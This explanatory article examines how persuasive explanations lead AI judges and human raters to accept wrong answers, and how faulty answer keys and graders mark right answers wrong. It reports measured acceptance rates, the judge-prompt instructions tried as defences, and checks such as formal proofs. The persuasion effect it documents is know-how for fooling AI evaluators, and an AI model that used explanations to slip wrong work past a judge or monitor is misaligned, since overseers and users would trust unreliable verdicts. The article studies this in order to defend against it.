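Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they received an explanation. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations, and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any extra text, even the empty paragraph, so the arguments seem to have had little effect on it. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the empty paragraph also helped it, which is hard to explain. Luna's resistance did not extend to the everyday photographs, where it caught fewer wrong answers with explanations than without.

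The other four commercial judges caught 4 to 13 points fewer wrong answers, and the eight openly available ones about 20 points fewer. Stronger judges may therefore be less vulnerable, and the study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. It also ran the commercial judges with the least reasoning their settings allowed. When six of the open models reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, plain explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.1 points without the reasoning. Those models are fairly small, so this result is weak evidence of how a large model would do with more reasoning.

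### Instructions that help some judges

Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of the judges from persuasive explanations by adding one sentence to their instructions.

| Instruction added | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
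| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Without any explanation, the same judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers, so even the best instruction recovered less than half of the loss. Its effect also varied widely between models. Telling judges to be conservative raised the rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it from 12.5% to 11.5% for InternVL3.5-8B. On the average rates, this instruction moved c, which measures bias toward accepting or rejecting, from about −0.95 to −0.79. It barely changed d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, from 0.52 to 0.55. The instruction mostly made the judges stricter, which also leads them to reject more right answers.

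Hiding the explanation restores judges' higher rejection rate for wrong answers, but it also doubles their rejection rate for right ones, from 11.3% to 22.5%. It does not help when the explanation itself needs checking, as with a legal argument. Ordinary chatbot replies also mix the answer with the explanation. The plain explanation raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points when the researchers merged it with the answer into one text, compared with 14.1 when the two were separate.

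Mancoridis and Hitzig asked ten models to produce something that met a condition, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether their output met it. The models whose judgments more often agreed with their own output also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. With only ten models, this can't show that one causes the other, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is correct.

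### How explanations affect people

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations written by a language model also influence people in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge, and used the official answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The researchers showed each answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and five people rated each version from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), which gave 3,000 ratings. Ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

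| | No argument | Argument for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Social: right answers | 4.10 | 3.84 |
| Social: wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General: right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 |
| General: wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible to readers, but made right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues at length that an obvious fact is plausible, readers start to wonder whether it is only plausible. By contrast, arguments in favour raised the average ratings that 17 language models gave to both kinds of answer when they rated the same answers.

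The human result is in one way worse than the JUPE result. The AI judges moved their threshold but kept most of their limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People still rated right answers higher on average, but the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones.

However, the raters were judging plausibility, not correctness. Someone who reads that a dropped glass could land on a trampoline and then rates "the glass bounces" as more plausible hasn't necessarily made a mistake. People also know a lot about everyday life, so the study doesn't show what would happen with less familiar subjects.

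### Students and circuit diagrams

A small study of electronics students is closer to ordinary use. In *Human-AI Interaction* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026), 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a digital circuits course compared AI assistants' answers to ten exercises. A typical exercise was to find the sequence of states a counter goes through, which depends on exactly how its parts are connected. The assistants were versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and each student compared two at a time.

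On the first seven exercises, no assistant matched the official solution. The models tended to describe a standard textbook counter instead of the one in the diagram. In 68% of their judgements on these exercises, students called a wrong answer correct, although they could choose "none of them". Thota and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' confident, well-structured explanations.

The study can't establish that cause, because the students never rated answers without explanations. They also knew which assistants they were comparing and chose the pairs themselves, so a product's reputation may have influenced them. The researchers used another AI model, Perplexity, to determine whether the answers matched the official solutions, and reported only descriptive statistics. The 68% also doesn't show whether the students were lenient or unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calculating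 d′ and c would also require the rate at which students rejected right answers, but the assistants gave no right answers on these seven exercises.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, saw a similar tendency when people evaluated several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser. Their evidence is mainly qualitative.

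### Right answers marked wrong

Judges who are suspicious of plausible answers risk rejecting correct ones that contradict their expectations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

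An answer key is therefore only as reliable as the experts' solutions. The experts rechecked theirs because the model's answers differed. If an expert and the model make the same mistake, their answers agree, so this procedure can't reveal it.

Wrong keys and faulty graders are common in physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists at Yale and elsewhere audit six widely used benchmarks. They attributed 308 apparent or possible model errors to one of three causes:

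- In 194 cases, the benchmark was at fault, because the reference solution was wrong or the question was ambiguous or incomplete.
- In 95 cases, the question and the reference were sound and the model was right, but the grader rejected its answer.
- In only 19 cases (6%) had the model made a mistake.

One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit.

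After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 26.5% to 90.2% on a sample of questions from PHYBench, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt. The before and after figures don't cover identical sets of questions, because the auditors removed some flawed ones and had the expertise to check only 56 of CritPt's 70. On four of the six benchmarks, they also examined only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so they would have missed wrong answers that the grader had accepted. But that can't account for most of the gains. The original CritPt test is still in use, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists a top score of 35.7%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

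A developer who trains a model against a grader like this penalises the model for correct answers that the grader rejects. A more lenient grader would accept more of those answers, but also more wrong ones. To reduce both errors at once, the grader needs better evidence, which in signal detection terms means a higher d′.

### Checks that an explanation can't influence

For some tasks, a computer can check the result without reading the explanation. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas, so that no human or AI had to decide whether two differently written expressions were equal. In one problem, they replaced a general formula for a conversion rate with its value for two given particle masses. Asking for numbers removes one source of grading error, but the answer key must still be right and the question clear. After the final runs, they found that the conventions were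 not fully specified in two questions, and they changed the key to allow for the conventions the models had chosen.

Similarly, a persuasive comment in the code doesn't affect a test that runs the program and checks its output. But tests catch only the faults they cover, and a badly written test can reject a correct program. *PHYRD* (2026) points out that in theoretical physics, a program that runs or a number that matches doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid.

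Machine-checked proofs come closest to avoiding both errors. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. The program doesn't use an answer key, so it can't reject a result for being unexpected, and how convincing the proof sounds doesn't affect the check. AI agents have recently solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and published formal proofs of the results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The checker also rejects correct proofs that skip steps, but it shows where the gap is, so the author can fill it.

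No such check exists for most of what people ask AI systems to do. A computer can't prove that a faint mark on a scan is harmless, that a summary is fair or that a research question is worth asking. Sometimes the truth comes out later, for instance through a biopsy. A developer can collect such cases, include both right and wrong answers, and measure how often a judge accepts each kind. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately, along with d′ and c.

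The two rates also allow a correction. If a judge accepts a share τ of right answers, a share f of wrong ones and a share s of all answers, then the share that is really right is

p = (s − f) / (τ − f)

For the JUPE judges with plain explanations, τ is 0.874, f is 0.703 and s is 0.783, so the estimate is 0.080 / 0.171, or 47%. This matches the true figure because all three numbers come from the same 180 answers. The rates could differ on new questions, and because τ and f are so close, an error of 2 points in s would change the estimate by about 12 points. Even an accurate estimate would not show which of the accepted answers were wrong.
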